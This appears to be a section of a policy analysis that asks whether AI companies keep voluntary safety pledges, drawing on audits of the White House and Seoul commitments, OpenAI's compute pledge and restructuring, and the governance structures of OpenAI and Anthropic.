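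Publicity seems to help too. In the emissions study, firms with more media coverage on greenhouse gases met their targets more often and dropped them less often. Chava, Du and Malakar (2021) found that companies that discussed environmental topics in calls with financial analysts later reduced their toxic releases. Raghunandan and Rajgopal, who cite this finding, suggest that such talk differs from the Roundtable statement because it often answers an analyst's question. But neither finding shows that publicity caused the better conduct, since companies with good news to report may attract or welcome more questions.

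### How well the comparison fits AI companies

According to Jennifer Nash, trade associations have imposed environmental codes on their members in industries that the public considers untrustworthy or inherently unsafe. AI developers have similar reasons to reassure the public, and their safety frameworks have much in common with Responsible Care, the chemical industry's program. Each AI company writes its own thresholds and does most of its own assessment, and no association can expel it. The frameworks also tend to prescribe procedures, such as running an evaluation, because there is no agreed measure of how much danger remains afterwards.

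This lack of a measure makes the AI case worse than the chemical one. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care only because the law made plants report their releases, and they considered such a study almost impossible in many other industries. When outsiders cannot observe performance, a careless company can join a pledge and look the same as a careful one. Competition between AI developers is another disadvantage, since the nuclear operators could share their failures with little fear of losing customers to each other.

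Pledges may be more effective in AI because there are few developers. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, observes that the harm from failing to self-regulate often falls on a whole industry rather than on the firm responsible, which tempts each firm to leave the effort to others. One of 1,500 chemical firms could reasonably think that its own conduct would not change the industry's reputation, but one of five leading AI developers could not, because a serious accident there might bring strict regulation on the whole industry.

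AI companies also attract far more attention than most firms with an emissions target. When Anthropic withdrew its unconditional promise to pause, critics compared the old text with the new one and published their objections. No newspaper did this for the 320 emissions targets that disappeared. R is therefore probably higher for a leading AI developer than it was for those firms, though it was not high enough to keep Anthropic from withdrawing its promise.

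Each study's relevance depends on the type of commitment. The Roundtable evidence suggests that a mission statement will change little on its own, especially if the company's internal documents contradict it. For a framework that specifies a test and the result that would block a release, the evidence on dated emissions targets is more relevant. None of these studies compared public benefit corporations with ordinary ones, so they don't show whether the legal form that OpenAI and Anthropic have chosen affects conduct.

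An average can also hide differences between firms. If Responsible Care led a third of its members to pollute less and gave another third an excuse to relax their efforts, the average effect could be zero even though the programme constrained some members. With 1,500 firms, researchers could in principle identify which ones. Five AI developers are too few for this kind of statistical analysis, so evidence on whether a particular developer keeps its promises has to come from its own record.

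## Audits of AI companies against their public pledges

Auditors take a list of pledges, look for evidence that each AI company kept them, and give the company a score or grade. They work mostly from what the companies choose to publish.

### The White House commitments

The most detailed audit concerns the voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the White House. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more that September, and Apple in July 2024. The eight commitments covered testing models for dangers, sharing information about risks, protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could use to run it), rewarding outsiders who report flaws, marking AI-generated content, publishing reports on models, researching risks to society, and applying AI to problems such as cancer and climate change. The commitments did not define what would count as keeping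 them, and nobody set up a way to monitor them.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. A company scored 1 on an indicator if documents it had published by December 31, 2024 showed that it met the criterion, and 0 otherwise. The researchers gathered each company's model reports, policies and blog posts, then used Perplexity, an AI search service, to look for anything they had missed. They excluded leaks, news reports and outside analysis so that each company controlled its own score. Two of the four researchers scored every item separately, and all four discussed the disagreements.

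For example, the commitment on model weights included "a robust insider threat detection program", meaning measures to catch employees who might steal or leak a model. Wang and colleagues looked for evidence that a company ran such a programme for its own models or AI services. Anthropic scored 1 because its Responsible Scaling Policy indicated that it had one. Salesforce offered insider threat detection as a service, but scored 0 because it did not clearly say that it protected its own AI systems this way. OpenAI scored 0 for lack of evidence, although the source listed beside that score is an article headlined "OpenAI is Hiring Someone to Investigate its Own Employees". Palantir scored 1 by default because, as far as Wang and colleagues knew, it did not develop frontier models.

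On average, companies met 53% of the 30 indicators. OpenAI met the most, with 25 (83%), followed by Anthropic with 24 and Google with 23. Apple met the fewest, with four (13%). The two scorers initially agreed on 76% of the items, compared with the 50% expected if they had scored at random. They disagreed on about seven indicators per company, so the differences among the top three are too small to support a ranking.

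The companies did worst on the security of model weights, for which Wang and colleagues report an average of 17%, with 11 companies at zero. Those figures include Palantir as a zero, but their tables give it full credit, which would raise the average to 23% and leave ten companies at zero. Credit given by default also raised the highest average, 92% for marking AI-generated content, because companies whose models produced no audio or images received full credit. Half of Palantir's 14 points were for promises that did not apply to it.

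The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association concerned with AI safety, had the six highest scores. They averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten companies. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, against 45% for those that signed in September. The two comparisons largely overlap, because six of the seven July signatories belonged to the forum. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37%, which suggests that membership matters more than early signing, though one company is weak evidence. Wang and colleagues also accepted membership itself as evidence for two indicators on information sharing, which could explain up to 7 of the 33 percentage points between members and other companies.

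### What the scores measure

A company that scored 0 may still have kept its promise, because only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. Companies also have good reasons not to describe their defences against theft in detail. Wang and colleagues think most companies could disclose more without harm, because for each indicator on model weights, at least one company had published enough to meet it.

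Wang and colleagues set a minimum standard and gave credit for constructive steps even when a company also did something that undermined them, so a score of 1 does not prove good conduct either. Meta received the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

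The companies rated themselves even more generously. Meta claimed to have met the commitment on information sharing by publishing material about its models' capabilities and limitations, but Wang and colleagues gave credit only for sharing information that was not already public.

It is even harder to tell from the scores whether a commitment constrained anyone. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which they had commercial reasons to do anyway. Wang and colleagues also searched for evidence from the beginning of 2023 onward, six months before the first companies signed, so a company could score for something it did before promising it. Two months after signing, Anthropic adopted the policy that earned its insider-threat point. It may have done so because of the pledge, or it may already have planned to. Auditors would need to know when each practice began and why. Wang and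 colleagues suggest that companies report, six months after making a commitment, what they did differently because of it.

### A broader index and a different ranking

The *AI Safety Index* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades companies on their overall safety practices, including how they treat some of their pledges. For the July 2026 edition, the institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies and 37 indicators up to June 3, drawing on company documents, news reports, test results and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then assigned letter grades in six areas, each deciding how to weight the indicators. Not every expert graded every area. The institute averaged the grades, and no company received more than a C+.

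Anthropic scored highest, with 2.66 on a scale where 2.0 is a C and 3.0 is a B. OpenAI was second with 2.28, which is listed as a C in the institute's table and a C+ in its text. Google DeepMind scored 2.01. Meta, which had met 67% of the White House indicators, received a D+.

Some of the disagreement with Wang and colleagues may reflect changes at the companies, since the index uses evidence from 17 months later. But the two groups also assessed different things. Wang and colleagues gave Meta its point on children for the partnerships, whereas a reviewer for the index called the company "notorious for kids' safety issues" and cited a $375 million jury finding. The index reviewers were judging whether companies were safe enough, and a company can keep all its promises without meeting that standard.

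The index also covers conduct that no company had promised. One indicator records whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Other indicators record whether a company signed particular commitments, so the index mixes making promises with keeping them. Outsiders cannot see how far the seven experts disagreed, because the institute keeps individual grades confidential. By contrast, Wang and colleagues published a justification for every score, so a reader who disagrees with one can change it and recalculate the total.

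OpenAI and xAI both received lower grades than in the winter 2025 edition. Some of the decline may come from changes to the assessment, since the institute had added a reviewer and two indicators, on safety incidents and military use.

Both audits depend on companies telling the truth. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify individual claims and has to assume official reports are accurate. Its survey does sometimes produce unflattering answers, such as OpenAI's disclosure that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of serious incidents. xAI answered an earlier survey but not this one. Meyer and Rowan expected organisations whose policies are for show to minimise inspection, so a company that stops answering questions deserves some suspicion, though it may have decided the index was unfair.

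### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made AI safety commitments. More had joined by February 2025, when the UK government last updated its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). According to a summary by the law firm Freshfields, each company pledged to publish a safety framework with thresholds above which it considered a risk intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them. Each also pledged to release details of the thresholds before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

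METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, keeps a list of the published frameworks. In late 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* named six signatories that had not published one: 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on devices. Ten of the original 16 signatories had published a framework of the kind they had promised. Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had none in June 2026, about 16 months after the deadline.

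| Company | White House indicators met (evidence to December 2024) | AI Safety Index, July 2026 | Promised Seoul framework published by June 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 80% | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | 83% | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google or Google DeepMind | 77% | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | 67% | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | Did not sign | 0.88 | No |
| xAI | Did not sign | 0.65 | Yes |
| Mistral | Did not sign | 0.33 | No |

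The deadline probably had some effect. Meta and xAI both published their first frameworks in 2025, the year they were due, and neither had an obvious commercial reason to do so then. But publishing a document takes little effort, and anyone can check whether it exists. Holding back a model is a much greater sacrifice, and the companies themselves decide when their thresholds require it.

Reviewers for the index criticized Meta for not disclosing thresholds and xAI for having no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a release decision. An auditor who checks only whether a framework exists would give both companies full marks. The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, which all still count as having published a framework, had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat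 from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interpreted this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement.

### Late reports

A company can also keep a promise to publish a model's safety results but publish them too late for customers and outside researchers, who need them when they start using the model. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 as an experimental version and published its model card, a document describing the model and its tests, some weeks later. Whether that broke a promise depends on whether an experimental version counts as a release. If it doesn't, a company can delay its report by labeling a model experimental.

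Wang and colleagues' method would not reveal such a delay. They scored each company on one flagship model, Gemini 1.0 in Google's case, and looked for a report published at any time before their cut-off date. To measure delays, an auditor would have to record when each model became available to the public and when its report appeared.

Other promised documents have no clear due date, so outsiders cannot tell whether a missing one is late or abandoned. Meta's safety framework commits the company to publishing a specification of how each of its most advanced models should behave. In June 2026, the Future of Life Institute found no such specification for Meta's Muse Spark.

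Even a report published on release day may come too late, because the company may already have been using the model internally. OpenAI told the institute that outside testing finished only after the model had been broadly used inside the company for some period. If the tests had found the model dangerous, employees would already have been using it. The White House and Seoul audits recorded nothing about this internal use.

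### OpenAI's promise of 20% of its computing power

In July 2023, the month it signed the White House commitments, OpenAI announced a team to work on "superalignment", the problem of controlling AI systems far more capable than people. It promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this work over four years. In an opinion piece that month, *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead*, Shapira described the promise as 20% of the company's compute resources. That could mean much more, because OpenAI's supply was growing.

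The following May, Kahn (2024) reported in Fortune that the team had never received the 20% of computing power OpenAI had promised it, citing people familiar with the team's work. According to Quartz's summary of the report, OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for graphics processors, the chips that train and run AI models, and its allocation never came close to 20%. By then both of the team's leaders had resigned, and OpenAI had dissolved the team and was folding its work into wider research, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Goldman and Kahn (2024). The New Yorker later put the team's share at 1% to 2%, on the company's oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew.

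In August 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that the company was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the company, and presented this as what it had said a year earlier. His version no longer reserves the computing power for one team's research, so the company could count safety work it needs for its products anyway, such as training a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests.

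To check either version, an outsider would need to know how much computing power OpenAI had, how much of it went to safety, and what counted as safety. Only OpenAI could supply that information. Unlike the firms in the emissions study, it published no record that outsiders could use to work out the result.

The schedule was also unclear. One of Kahn's sources said OpenAI had never settled whether it meant 20% each year for four years or 5% a year. Suppose the company had 100 units of computing power a year in July 2023 and its supply then doubled annually, to 200, 400 and 800 units.

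| What the promise might mean | Owed in the first year | Owed over four years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% of the 2023 supply each year | 5 units | 20 units |
| 20% of the 2023 supply each year | 20 units | 80 units |
| 20% of the current supply each year | 20 units | 300 units |

A team that received 2 units in the first year got less than it was owed on every reading of the pledge. But if OpenAI had promised only a total of 20 units by July 2027, with no yearly minimum, it could have supplied all of them in the last year, using 2.5% of what it had by then. On that reading, nobody could have proved a breach when the team closed after ten months.

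The reports of a shortfall rely on unnamed sources, some of whom may have left OpenAI on bad terms, and Fortune and the New Yorker may have spoken to the same people. Still, OpenAI could have answered the reports by publishing the percentage of computing power the team had received, which would have told competitors little about the company's total supply. OpenAI would have had a strong reason to publish the figure if it had been close to 20%, so the fact that it didn't makes the reports more credible.

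If the reports are right, the outcome fits the cost model. To keep the promise, OpenAI had to give the team chips it could otherwise use for its products. A breach was unlikely to be detected as long as insiders kept quiet, and the penalty seems to have been small even after they talked. OpenAI still came first in the White House audit, which used evidence from up to seven months after Kahn's report. The 20% pledge was not one of the eight commitments, and Wang and colleagues had excluded press reports. They gave OpenAI the point for advancing safety research because it had written its Preparedness Framework.

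## OpenAI's nonprofit board and Anthropic's trust

The board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI had the authority to overrule the company's managers if they did withhold the computing power they had promised to safety research. OpenAI and Anthropic each gave such a body power over the business because they expected commercial pressure to threaten their missions. OpenAI's board used its strongest power in November 2023, when it fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he was reinstated within days. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is not known to have been in a comparable conflict.

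### From charity to capped profit

OpenAI's founders incorporated it in Delaware in December 2015 as a nonprofit that relied on donations. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* quotes OpenAI's certificate of incorporation, which said its purpose was to fund the research, development and distribution of AI technology that would benefit the public. OpenAI would also "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". This passage required very little, because it did not mention safety and "when applicable" let the directors decide whether to publish anything. Normally, only the directors and the state attorney general could have sued to enforce it.

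Donations soon fell far short of what advanced AI cost. OpenAI's nonprofit reported contributions of $33.6 million for 2019 and $1,611 for 2022 in its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*, the annual form that American charities file publicly. By 2022, the money came from investors through a for-profit subsidiary that OpenAI had created in 2019 and put under the nonprofit board's control.

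The subsidiary's partnership agreement gave the charitable purpose priority over profit, and OpenAI advised investors to regard their money as something like a donation. Investors agreed to cap their profits at up to 100 times their investment. OpenAI also promised that licences for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, would benefit the nonprofit and humanity instead of investors.

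OpenAI's cap on investor returns was loose. *Amoral Drift* calculates that a cap of 100 times Microsoft's $13 billion investment would have allowed returns of $1.3 trillion. By 2026 Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI, which Elon Musk's lawsuit described as an $800 billion venture. At that valuation, Microsoft's stake would be worth roughly 16 times its investment. If Microsoft's cap was the full 100 times, it had not yet reduced Microsoft's returns when OpenAI abolished the caps in 2025.

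Most OpenAI employees moved to the for-profit side and received equity there. The nonprofit reported 11 employees for 2020, two for 2023 and one for 2024. Its directors therefore had almost no staff of their own to help them supervise a fast-growing company, and they depended on the company's managers to tell them what it was doing.

### The promise to stop competing

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before it did, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". Keeping this promise would be extremely expensive. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

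The promise applies only if the rival has the right values, takes safety seriously, is close to AGI and is ahead of OpenAI. If OpenAI's leaders thought each condition was 80% likely to be met, independently of the others, the chance of all four being met would be 41% (0.8⁴), and they could sincerely conclude that the promise probably did not apply. They could also avoid it by racing harder, since OpenAI would have no rival to assist while it stayed ahead.

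There is no known case of OpenAI declaring that a rival met the condition, or of a rival asking for help on that basis. Anthropic is an obvious candidate, because former OpenAI employees founded it and professed a commitment to safety from the start. But OpenAI would have to accept a competitor's claim to be careful, and it never named anyone else to judge such claims.

OpenAI's contract with Microsoft is more precise than its charter. Under the terms that Fortune (2025) reported, Microsoft, which had money at stake, keeps its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until AGI "is verified" or until 2030, whichever comes first. The charter's promise to humanity has no verification requirement or deadline, although OpenAI could lose most of its business by keeping it.

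### Altman's dismissal and return

OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later said the aim was to make OpenAI "more able to achieve its mission". The structure was supposed to make this kind of decision possible, since the directors needed nobody's permission and had no duty to increase profits.

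Nearly all of OpenAI's employees then threatened to resign, and Microsoft assured them of jobs. Within days the board reinstated Altman, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left. OpenAI reported three voting directors at the end of that year. A year later it had nine, and *Amoral Drift* describes the replacements as mostly drawn from the top of government and the technology industry.

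*Amoral Drift* attributes the board's defeat to "superstakeholders", meaning employees and suppliers who own a large share of a company's future profits and whose work or equipment the company cannot do without. No court or shareholder forced the board to back down. OpenAI had shielded its board from ordinary shareholders but had given equity to those who could shut it down. Altman had said a few months earlier that OpenAI's work would be effectively paralysed if Microsoft cut it off from its servers.

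Employees also had a lot of money at stake, because they were waiting to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the previous year. After the dismissal, outside investors were pulling out of such sales and considering writing their holdings down to zero. The employees' sale went through in February 2024, with Altman back in charge.

Money may not have been the employees' only motive. They might have believed that Altman was the best person to carry out the mission, or resented the board for explaining so little. *Amoral Drift* admits that it can only speculate about what happened. Employees could have signed the letter demanding Altman's return to protect their shares, to protect the mission, or for both reasons, and those with both may not have known which had persuaded them.

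In that letter, employees said the directors had told OpenAI's leaders that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". In principle, a charity should be willing to close a business that no longer serves its purpose. But Microsoft's offer made this threat much weaker. Closing OpenAI probably would not have ended the work the board was worried about, because the same researchers could have continued it at a company not controlled by a nonprofit.

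OpenAI's nonprofit structure did change a decision, since a board that answered to investors would have had strong reasons not to remove a successful chief executive so abruptly. But the decision was reversed in less than a week. A governance commitment that gives a body control over a company also has to give it a way to withstand the reaction when it uses that control. OpenAI's board had no other source of computing power and could not stop the company's staff from leaving together.

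### The plan to end nonprofit control

In late 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion from investors, which would turn into debt unless the company restructured into a more conventional one without caps on profits, as Gioino (2026) explains in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*. That December, OpenAI announced that it would turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation and give the nonprofit a "significant" stake. Under this plan, the nonprofit would have become a wealthy shareholder without control of the business.

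Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, had begun a review on October 9, 2024, after news of the plan. Under Delaware law, she represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), her office hired its own lawyers and a financial adviser and worked with Rob Bonta, California's attorney general. In April 2025, a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to protect the charity's assets.

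OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control after all. It said it made the decision after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the two attorneys general. Ten days later, in OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), its lawyers told Bonta that the petitioners had "serious misconceptions" about its charitable purpose.

This is unusually good evidence that a governance commitment constrained an AI company. OpenAI had announced a plan with billions of dollars at stake, then did something else. Both the company and the Delaware authorities link the change to the review. Musk's lawsuit and public criticism may have contributed alongside the attorneys general, but those critics had little leverage except through charity law.

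The commitment worked because OpenAI could not revise it alone, which made R in the cost model high. The attorneys general could act before the change was complete, including by suing to block it, and neither stood to gain from the company's growth. By contrast, the directors who opposed Altman in 2023 were inside the company and easier to replace.

### The conditions of October 2025

OpenAI completed its recapitalisation on October 28, 2025. The for-profit arm became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation. The foundation received about 26% of the shares, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the rest. The foundation alone appoints and removes the company's directors, so its control differs from its ownership share, although Gioino describes the recapitalisation as the nonprofit giving up 74% of control.

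The two attorneys general agreed not to object in return for 20 concessions, set out in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and a statement from Delaware. JD Supra's *CA and DE AGs Secure Safety and Oversight Commitments* lists several of the Delaware concessions. The company must have the same mission as the nonprofit and put public safety and security ahead of shareholders' interests. It must also give the nonprofit continued access to its research and notify the attorney general before any major change in governance.

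The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can review the company's development work and stop a product's release, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). This power is more direct than the power to dismiss a chief executive. Delaying one model for a month does not threaten every employee's shares, so the staff would have less reason to revolt. The committee may also be more willing to act because it can do so in small steps.

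The committee's independence is limited. OpenAI had a year to ensure that at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including the committee's chair, did not also sit on the company's board. The other directors can serve on both boards, and those who do must supervise decisions that they made or approved at the company. *Amoral Drift* cites research on foundation-owned companies suggesting that some separation between the foundation's directors and the company's management helps keep profit motives from capturing the management.

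Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the nonprofit's control over OpenAI "is illusory because there is no evidence of the nonprofit ever imposing its values". The board's dismissal of Sam Altman in November 2023 is evidence that it tried. Weissman's criticism is stronger if he means that the nonprofit has never successfully overruled the business on an important matter, and the new terms alone are not enough to rebut that.

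Not For Private Gain, a campaign against the original plan, was less dismissive than some other critics. Its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) still described the outcome as contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but called it "a substantial improvement" on the first proposal. In a later update, Not For Private Gain (2026) said the most important concession was the rule that the company's directors may consider only the mission when deciding safety and security matters. On other matters, they can also weigh shareholders' interests.

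Much therefore depends on which decisions count as safety decisions. The decision whether to release a model that could help someone build a weapon clearly counts. Adding a feature that keeps teenagers talking to a chatbot for longer might be a safety decision or an ordinary product decision, and the company's directors will usually classify it first. The attorneys general can challenge that classification, but only if they learn about it.

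The terms did not seem to deter investors. Two months later the Japanese conglomerate SoftBank finalised a $41 billion investment in OpenAI, according to a Fletcher School article by Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor there. SoftBank may have expected the safety rules to cost little, or expected OpenAI to earn enough to afford them.

### What happened to "safely"

Ebrahim also noticed that the mission in OpenAI's tax return for 2024 no longer mentioned safety. Willison (2026) compared the returns in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* and found that "safely" first appeared in the one for 2022. Gioino, who reported that the 2024 return had removed the word, wrote that it was "found in every IRS filing previously", but neither the filings nor Gioino's own list of the wordings supports this.

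| Tax year | What changed in the mission | Reference to safety |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 and 2017 | Original wording: benefit "humanity as a whole", free of any need for financial return, while sharing plans openly | Help the world build "safe AI technology" |
| 2018 and 2019 | Removed the aim of sharing plans and capabilities openly | Unchanged |
| 2020 | Removed "as a whole" | Unchanged |
| 2021 | OpenAI would build general-purpose AI itself | Develop and deploy "safe AI technology" |
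| 2022 and 2023 | Added "safely" before "benefits humanity" | "Safely" and "safe AI technology" |
| 2024 | Cut to one sentence: to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity" | None |

"Safely" was in only two of the nine returns, but every return before the one for 2024 mentioned "safe AI technology". OpenAI did remove safety from the statement, although the change was less of a break with a long-standing formula than the press account implied. (The returns also show six wordings and five changes, not the six changes in Gioino's headline.)

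The same edit removed the claim that OpenAI was "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", which had been in every earlier version. Altman signed the tax return on November 17, 2025, three weeks after the recapitalisation, when that claim would have been hard to defend.

OpenAI says it rephrased its mission but kept the same goal, which it still planned to pursue mainly by trying to build safe AGI. The 2018 charter had already used almost the same sentence as the short wording. Elsewhere in the 2024 return, OpenAI still described its aim as AI that "safely benefits humanity". That phrase introduces its account of the Safety and Security Committee, which the nonprofit formed in May 2024, the month the superalignment team closed.

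An earlier deletion attracted less attention. In its tax return for 2022, OpenAI wrote that its related companies were legally bound to pursue the mission, such as by following "uncompromised principles of safety and broad benefit" and being "unencumbered by profit incentives". In the return for 2023, it still wrote that they were legally bound but removed the explanation of what that meant.

Willison notes that tax authorities can use the mission statement when they judge whether a nonprofit should keep its tax exemption. Ebrahim worries that boards will be harder to hold accountable for safety if neither the foundation's mission nor the company's mentions it. The 2025 conditions partly address this concern, because they require the company to put safety first and give two attorneys general the means to enforce this.

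His concern still applies to the rule that directors may consider only the mission in safety decisions. The mission no longer specifies how AGI should benefit humanity. A director who wanted to release a model quickly could argue in good faith that people would benefit from having it sooner. A colleague could once have replied that the 2023 wording required the benefit to come "safely", but she would now have to rely on the conditions agreed with the states or on her own view of what benefits humanity.

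### Musk's lawsuit

Musk helped found OpenAI, donated $38 million to it and later started xAI, a competitor. In August 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman and others in federal court in California. Delaware does not give donors the right to sue directors for neglecting their duties, so he claimed instead that his donations had created a charitable trust, that Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman had breached it by building a for-profit business, and that Microsoft had helped them.

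The Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) describes the three-week trial, which included questions about a journal Brockman had kept. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, compared the for-profit arm to a museum gift shop that takes over the museum and sells its Picassos. OpenAI's witnesses answered that Musk had wanted control of the company and stopped funding it when the others refused.

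On May 18, 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, said she would accept it. The jury never decided whether OpenAI had broken its promises, but OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, called the verdict "substantive" and said OpenAI was a mission-driven nonprofit. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, answered that there had been no finding on the breach and that he planned to appeal.

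Musk and OpenAI disputed whether he had sued in time. He had three years to bring his claim for breach of trust, so the alleged breach had to date from August 2021 or later. OpenAI argued that he had stopped donating directly in 2017 and that it had set up the for-profit arm in 2019. Musk argued that the breach was not complete until Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023, or at least that he was unaware of it until then.

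Time limits on lawsuits make mission drift hard to challenge. If a donor had sued in 2019, OpenAI would have replied that the nonprofit was still in control and that profits were capped. If a donor waits until the changes add up to something serious, a court may decide that the time limit started with the first change. The attorneys general avoided this problem in 2024 because they reviewed a plan that OpenAI had not yet carried out.

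Musk was also poorly suited to defend OpenAI's mission, since he would have benefited from damage to a rival. His expert attributed $134 billion of OpenAI's value to his donations. But people with no stake in the outcome rarely have the money or the legal right to bring such a case.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic tried to keep investors from controlling its board, but it did not put a charity in charge. It gave a special class of shares, Class T, to a trust with the same purpose as the company. Once Anthropic had passed certain milestones, these shares would elect three of its five directors. *Amoral Drift* gives the date as May 24, 2027 or eight months after Anthropic had raised $6 billion in total, whichever came first, and calculates that this meant 2025 at the latest. Ordinary stockholders would elect one of the other two directors, and preferred stockholders would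 elect the other.

The trust has indirect power because it can choose a majority of the directors, who can replace the chief executive or refuse to approve a release. Its appointments to the board include Jay Kreps, the chief executive of the software company Confluent, in 2024, and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, in 2025. Both had far more experience running technology companies than working on AI safety. They might still defend the mission, but their careers give little evidence of whether they would put it ahead of growth.

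Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees, who serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. By early 2025 two had left and the others had not replaced them. *Amoral Drift* argues that trustees with such short terms are unlikely to come to see themselves as the company's owners, an attitude that research on foundation-owned firms suggests would help.

It is also unclear who would act if the trustees neglected their duties. An ordinary trust has beneficiaries who can sue, but Anthropic's has a purpose instead. Its lawyers say the company can enforce the agreement, as can groups of stockholders who have owned enough shares for long enough. *Amoral Drift* observes that stockholders might sue trustees who cost them money but would be unlikely to sue trustees who allowed a dangerous and profitable product. Anthropic's trust appears to have nobody to represent humanity, as an attorney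 general does for OpenAI's nonprofit.

Anthropic has said that a sufficiently large supermajority of stockholders can change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, and that the required majority rises as the trust gains power. Anthropic included this provision because it considered the trust experimental and thought it might need correcting. Investors could use the provision to escape the trust's oversight, but many of them would have to agree publicly to weaken it.

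The stock market listing in late 2026 left the trust's majority in place. Because the founders hold most of the votes for the other seats, outside investors can no longer fill any of those seats against the founders' wishes. If the founders' votes also count towards the supermajority, investors could not override the trust without the founders. The trust would then be well protected from shareholders as long as the founders supported it, but much less protected if the founders and large investors acted together against it.

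A stock market listing can also push a company toward harmful activities. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who coined the term "amoral drift", argued that shareholders in a public company may sell to a bidder who promises higher profits from such activities, even if they dislike the harm. Each shareholder owns too few shares to feel responsible. Directors who want to keep their jobs then pursue those profits before a bidder can. Anthropic is largely safe from this because a bidder could buy most of its ordinary shares and still not control the board.

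Anthropic's employees and suppliers are a more likely source of pressure, as they were at OpenAI. Two of its suppliers, Google and Amazon, have invested heavily in the company. After a listing, employees see the value of their shares every day, and a decision to withhold a model could reduce it within minutes. But they can also sell their shares, and an employee who has sold most of hers has less to lose from a cautious decision than OpenAI's staff had in 2023.

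### Guardians who are too weak or too strong

*Amoral Drift* predicts that both companies will move towards maximising profit. It argues that their structures protect well against ordinary shareholders, who were never the main threat, but poorly against everyone else with equity. If that is right, Anthropic's protections against investors matter less than how it pays its staff and whether it can buy computing power from several suppliers. Becoming a public benefit corporation would not help a company much, because it gives directors discretion but does not protect them against a walkout.

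Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School worry about the opposite danger. Governance Intelligence's *OpenAI, Anthropic and the governance risks of 'self-appointed mission guardians'* (2026) summarises their paper, which compares the two companies with the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to an independent board to protect the brand's social mission. The board largely chose its own members, and Unilever had little control over it.

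Ben & Jerry's announced in 2021 that it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli-controlled territories. Lawsuits followed, and several American state pension funds sold their shares in its parent company, Unilever. Fried and Reiter believe the dispute contributed to a loss of billions of dollars in Unilever's market value. Unilever then transferred rights that allowed sales to continue. Fried and Reiter call this "double trouble", because Ben & Jerry's board harmed investors without achieving its aim, and they see the same pattern in Altman's dismissal. OpenAI's directors put investors' money at risk, but most of them lost their seats, and several prominent safety researchers later left.

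Fried and Reiter prefer Anthropic's design in one respect, because its supermajority provision, which they call a "kill switch," limits how much damage the guardians can do to investors. They accept that it may also make the guardians less effective on safety. OpenAI has no equivalent, and its history as a charity makes its structure much harder to undo.

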